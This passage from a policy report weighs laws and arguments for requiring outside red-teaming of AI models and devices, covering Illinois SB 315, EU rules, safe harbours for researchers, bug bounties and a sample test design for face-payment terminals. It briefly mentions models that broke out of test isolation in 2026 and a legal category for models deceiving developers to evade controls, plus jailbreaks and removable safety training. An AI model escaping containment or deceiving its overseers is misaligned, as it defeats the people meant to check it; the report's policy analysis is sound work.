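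The rules on independence are the best part of the law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why.

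Rules like these would have made it much harder for Evolv to keep its scanner's poor results with knives out of the public report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether sponsoring an auditor's conference or hinting at more work next year would count.

A large developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could report that none were involved, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not claim an outside test that never happened.

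The Act contains no general ban on releasing a model that fails testing, but it holds developers to their own frameworks. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly made a developer liable for breaking its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins gives the same amounts for the final law. If a framework commits the company to hold back a dangerous model, releasing it anyway would be a violation that the state's attorney general could pursue. However, the company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could respond to a bad test result by lowering its standard and then releasing the model.

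### Incidents that the Illinois law would miss

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

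Had the law been in force, most of the 2026 break-ins during AI tests would not have qualified, because nobody reported injuries or losses on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face might fall under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue about whether breaking out of a test's isolation counts as deception. The law therefore would not have given the state an early count of incidents, the information that would have been most useful that summer.

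### Which rule imposes which duty

The table sets out the four duties under each binding rule, together with the optional Code of Practice and the revoked federal order.

| Rule | Test | Let outsiders test | Publish | Withhold after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including by attacking the model | No | No | Not automatically, but the Commission can order a recall |
| EU Code of Practice (optional) | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | Summaries in some cases | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |
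| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, against thresholds set beforehand | Outside assessment for some biometric systems | To customers | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for security | Outside assessment for some products | No | Yes, for known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| California and New York | Risk assessment by the developer's own methods | No | Summaries | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risk assessment by the developer's own methods | No, but an outside auditor checks compliance | Summaries and a redacted audit | Only if the developer's framework says so |
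| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Only a duty to report results | No | To the government only | No |

The binding rules also differ in when they start and what a violation can cost.

| Rule | Starts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
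| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 for most duties | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. The highest penalty in Illinois or New York for a single repeat violation is $3 million, or about 80 minutes of that company's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to make the company delay a major release, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

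## Arguments for and against requiring adversarial testing

Most of these rules let a company release a product that no outsider has attacked. The argument for requiring outside testing depends on four claims: vendors' own tests miss faults that outsiders find, buyers cannot judge security for themselves, faults cost less to repair before release, and voluntary testing is uneven. Different people defend each claim, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

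### What outsiders find

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that a developer's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent its users around the world. They list faults that outside researchers found in released language models, including safeguards that failed when users wrote in languages with little training data, and safety training that customers could remove through the developer's own customisation service.

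That list does not prove that the developers had missed these faults, since they may have known about them and kept quiet. The phone tests are better evidence that companies miss faults, because Nokia said its own tests had found no problem on phones that Which? unlocked with a photo. But outside testers miss things too. OpenAI's own longer tests of GPT-6 Astra found hacking abilities that Irregular's tests had not, so time and access may matter as much as independence.

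A regulator could measure what outsiders add by having both teams test the same version without seeing each other's results. If the vendor finds $a$ faults, the outsiders find $b$, and $m$ are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

Suppose the vendor finds 20 faults and the outsiders find 15. If 10 faults are on both lists, the estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 of them. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and the teams have found 32. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. None of the tests described so far included such a comparison.

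### What buyers can judge

According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), companies that build on somebody else's AI model may be unable or unwilling to test it, and trust that it is safe enough. Buyers of phones and weapons scanners are in a similar position. Price is a poor guide to a phone's security, since some expensive phones unlocked when shown a photo of their owner. Utica's school board could not have learned from the public report how many knives its scanners would miss.

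Buyers' ignorance is a reason to publish test results, and Which? already does this without a law requiring it. But publication did not persuade most phone makers to repair the fault Which? reported. It also does little for people who never chose the product, such as students who walk through a school's scanner, and their lack of choice is a better argument for requiring testing than buyers' ignorance.

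### Repairing faults early

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that many failures come from decisions made long before anyone writes code. It divides a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and recommends challenging the plans at every stage, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. Similarly, testers in China told Ren and colleagues that their late findings threatened product launches. However, the paper does not test its proposed method, so it provides no evidence of how much early testing saves.

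How much testing saves depends on the product. Tesla never fixed sign reading in its old cars, and fully fixing Windows Hello's face database would require a redesign, but OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Actual costs are hard to find. Feffer and colleagues report that the full cost was not disclosed for any of the six exercises they studied.

The calculation itself is simple. Let $c$ be the cost of a test and $q$ the chance that it finds a serious fault that would otherwise come out after release. If $H$ is the harm that the fault would do, and $R_b$ and $R_a$ are the costs of repairing it before and after release, the test is worth its cost when

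$$q\,(H + R_a - R_b) > c,$$

assuming that the maker does repair the fault. For the printed-photo test, $q$ was about 64% among the phones Which? tried, and $c$ is tiny compared with the cost of developing a phone. It is hard to see a good reason to skip that test. For a three-month attack on a language model, $c$ is much larger and nobody has a good estimate of $q$ or $H$.

### Uneven voluntary testing

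This claim has more published evidence than the other three. In Feffer and colleagues' six cases, developers used the term "red teaming" for testing of very different lengths. In two cases, testing went on for six or seven months before release. In others, crowdworkers or visitors to an event spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI laboratories in which 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. However, agreeing with a general statement is much easier than delaying a product because of it.

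The four claims together make a good case for more outside testing. They justify a legal requirement only if the compulsory tests are good, and most of the objections are about whether they would be.

### The danger of theatre

Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises they studied uncovered problematic behaviour and that none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of what they had fixed. Staff testers have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. Red teaming could then become an "approval-stamping process". Even Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current AI red teaming works.

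Developers may have fixed enough problems to make the six releases reasonable, so the releases do not prove that the tests were for show. Feffer and colleagues also found that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want more top-down guidance and requirements, and say that any law requiring red teaming before release should include a procedure for fixing the problems testers find.

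They offer a list of questions that a regulator could adapt. Before the test, the organisers would state which version of the system they are testing and what level of risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they would report the resources used, whether the test met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other evaluations it ran. A company could still run a weak test, but would have to describe it.

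A rule about what counts as a failure is harder to write. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. Of these, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt purely with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. A legal pass mark would be much easier to defend for the second kind, or for a payment terminal that should never accept a mask.

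### Tests that makers can learn

If the test never changes, a maker can design the product to pass it without making it much safer. Airport screeners learned to recognise the bag their testers always used. Regulators could keep one part of the test fixed, so that buyers can compare products, and let testers choose their own attacks in the rest.

The free part of the test creates a legal problem, because a maker that fails due to an attack it could not have foreseen will call the test unfair. The pass mark could reasonably apply only to the fixed part. If an attack in the free part succeeded, the maker would have to repair the fault.

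### Costs, testers and secrecy

A €50,000 test adds €50 to the price of each terminal for a firm that sells a thousand, and five cents for a firm that sells a million. Exempting small firms helps them but also exempts some risky products. Evolv, for example, earns far less than the revenue threshold for most of Illinois's duties. Charging larger firms higher fees would protect small firms without leaving their customers exposed.

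Few testers are formally qualified. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that only around 300 people hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, in an industry that employs nearly 70,000. Many people without accreditation are surely competent, but a law that required it would create a long queue. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre plans a scheme to vouch for firms that simulate attackers, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A requirement could start with the most dangerous products and expand as more testers qualify. Simple checks, such as holding up a photo, could start sooner because they don't require years of training.

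Publishing results can help attackers, though a failure rate for each kind of attack reveals much less than instructions for carrying it out. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name the important risks that testers chose not to test. Customers could then see what remains uncertain, but attackers would also learn where to look, so a regulator might sometimes have to keep such details confidential.

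A product may change the week after its test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends continuing tests after release because both systems and their surroundings change. Language models change so often that repeating a full test for every update would be impractical. A short fixed test could cover small updates, and a full test could follow changes that affect the product's defences.

### Who chooses the tester, and who pays

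Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest when companies select their own auditors. A tester who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and NCS4 was seeking further sponsorship from Evolv while it prepared its report. Having someone other than the company choose and pay the tester would weaken that incentive.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
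| Vendor chooses and pays directly | Quick, and the vendor can find a specialist | A harsh tester may lose the next contract |
| Regulator chooses, vendor pays | The vendor cannot shop for a lenient tester | The regulator may favour a few familiar firms |
| Lot chooses from an approved list, pooled fund pays | Nobody can reward a lenient tester with more work | The list may be short, or the draw may pick the wrong specialist |
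| Private body certifies the product | It can specialise in one kind of product | Certifiers may compete by being lenient |

Drawing lots from a separate list for each kind of product seems the best way to choose testers for routine tests. Every maker would pay into a fund, and testers would receive the same fee whatever they found. If only two firms can test a product, lots work badly and the regulator should choose the tester.

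A public body could also do the testing itself. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed three amendments to a British cyber security bill that concern statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. With a legal right of access, the institute would depend less on developers' goodwill, but it would still need enough staff to use that right.

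### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of faults. OpenAI runs one, and Longpre and colleagues also list Google, Anthropic and Meta. A bounty can attract far more people than a company could hire, and it costs little if they find nothing.

But a bounty cannot replace a measured test. Hunters usually report only their successes, so nobody knows how many attempts failed or whether anyone tried a particular attack. A month without reports may mean that the product is strong or that the reward was too small. Companies also decide which findings qualify. Longpre and colleagues reported that, in early 2024, these programmes' legal protections mostly covered traditional security faults, such as unauthorised access to an account, and excluded jailbreaks.

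OpenAI also invites outsiders to join a network that tests its models. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the company vets the members and commissions their work, which for some amounts to only five to ten hours a year.

### Public red teaming

Kennedy and colleagues propose that public bodies invite ordinary residents to attack AI systems. They describe three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public partners in 2024.

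The first was online, as part of a NIST pilot, and was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models fail in everyday settings by getting harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide.

The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a security conference in October. Four owners had submitted models or applications, including one that generated video from text. Two groups attacked these systems across six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's list of risks was for guiding testers. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Its data contributed to new benchmarks.

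These exercises show that a public body can recruit hundreds of people and pick out the talented ones, which could ease the shortage of testers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises would also help smaller companies that could not otherwise afford good testing. But their paper does not count the failures found or repaired, or compare the public's findings with those of the developers' own teams. Several of its authors worked for the organiser. The owners in the second exercise had applied to take part, so that exercise shows little about how a reluctant company would respond.

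### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

If companies tolerated uninvited testers, those testers could find many faults without a testing requirement. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. The evidence comes largely from conversations among researchers who did this work anyway, so we cannot tell from it how many others gave up.

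One proposal is for companies to make two voluntary promises. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to attack only systems within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone and follow coordinated disclosure, usually waiting 90 days before publishing. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

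Under the technical promise, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies unwilling to let others approve researchers could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review.

An obvious objection to giving researchers legal protection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how a person had behaved, which a court could examine afterwards, so malicious use would remain illegal. This answers the legal concern better than the practical one, because a company watching an attack in progress cannot yet know what the attacker will do with the result. Approving researchers in advance helps, but may exclude capable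 people who have no university affiliation.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for a safe harbour to policymakers, noting that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else takes such action.

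A safe harbour does not help a tester who cannot obtain the product. Evolv could keep IPVM from testing its scanner by refusing access. For such products, a law would have to give testers access as well as legal protection.

### The law on good-faith testing

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits and prosecutions over unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing.

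Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk by restricting the bypassing of technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption, and others asked for a similar one to study the "trustworthiness" of AI, such as whether a model is biased. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was probably deterring research. The signatures indicate concern but don't measure how much research people abandoned.

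The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. One of its officials, Suzy Wilson, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the office, thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright law. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had supported the researchers.

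The refusal did less damage to AI testing than it might appear, because the office also said that common testing techniques do not violate Section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for purposes other than security, probably remain illegal. If Perlmutter was right about the cause, an exemption would not have stopped account bans, and the technical safe harbour would help more.

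British testers have less protection. The Record reported in May 2026 that the government planned to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but only for scanning systems connected to the internet. Testers would have to stop as soon as they found a fault, before they could confirm it was real, and would need British nationality and an accreditation that about 300 people hold. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. These limits should have little effect on a consumer association that tests its own phone by holding a photo up to it, but they matter to anyone testing a system on a company's servers.

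### Reporting a flaw that several products share

Longpre and other researchers published a further proposal in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, it proposes that testers report flaws on a standard form, follow agreed rules and receive safe-harbour protection. A coordination centre would use tags to send each report to everyone it concerned. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about flaws that affect cybersecurity.

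Such a centre could have helped in July 2026, when one misconfigured test environment affected several developers, although the fault was in the testing and not in a released product. Researchers would also no longer have to guess which companies use a flawed model. But the centre would hold details of unrepaired faults that attackers would want to steal, and it could only pass on reports, without the power to make anyone act on them.

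### An illustration: testing a face-payment terminal

Suppose a regulator wants to test a terminal that charges a customer's account after recognising their face. The design below is an illustration with invented limits and prices.

The attacker in this threat model is a thief who has found photos and videos of the victim online and knows the phone digits that the terminal requests. The thief has €500, two weeks to prepare and a few minutes alone at the terminal. Covering an attacker who opens the casing and feeds in false video would require a separate injection test.

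Volunteers open test accounts, and a laboratory makes fakes of their faces using only the kind of pictures a thief could find. Unlike Kneron's tester, the volunteers do not pose for their masks. The laboratory gets five tries per volunteer with each kind of fake and may adjust the fake between tries. If any try succeeds, that volunteer counts as one success, because five tries with the same mask are not independent.

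**Pass mark.** The laboratory allows one success for each kind of fake. If a share $p$ of customers is vulnerable, the chance of seeing at most one success among $n$ volunteers is

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The regulator chooses $n$ so that a terminal at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time.

| Fake | Volunteers | Successes allowed | Limit on vulnerable customers |
|---|---|---|---|
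| Printed photo | 473 | 1 | 1% |
| Video on a screen | 473 | 1 | 1% |
| Mask made from photos | 93 | 1 | 5% |

If no successful attacks were allowed, testing the 1% limit would need only 299 volunteers. But a good terminal, with 0.2% of customers vulnerable, would fail about 45% of the time by chance. Allowing one successful attack among 473 volunteers cuts this to about 24%. The limit for masks is looser to contain costs, because 93 masks at €300 each already come to about €28,000.

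All 473 volunteers also try to pay with their own faces, and the terminal may refuse no more than 14 of them, or 3%.

The regulator chooses the laboratory at random and pays it from a pooled fund. After the fixed test, the laboratory has two weeks to try any other attack within the threat model, including crude masks like Bkav's. If an attack works, the maker must fix the fault and the laboratory must repeat the attack before the terminal goes on sale.

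The maker needs a new full test if it changes the camera, the liveness detection or the matching threshold, and after two years even if none of these change. Smaller software updates need only a photo test on 59 new volunteers in which no photo succeeds, which would put the vulnerable share below 5%. A confirmed theft using a fake, or a credible report from an outside tester, triggers a test of that attack within 30 days.

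The regulator publishes the laboratory's name, the terminal's software version, the threat model, and the numbers of volunteers, attempts and successes for each kind of fake. It also publishes how many genuine customers the terminal refused and the date of every repair, but withholds instructions for making a successful fake. If terminals already in shops fail a retest, the regulator announces the failure at once, and shops must ask for a PIN with every face payment until the repaired version passes.
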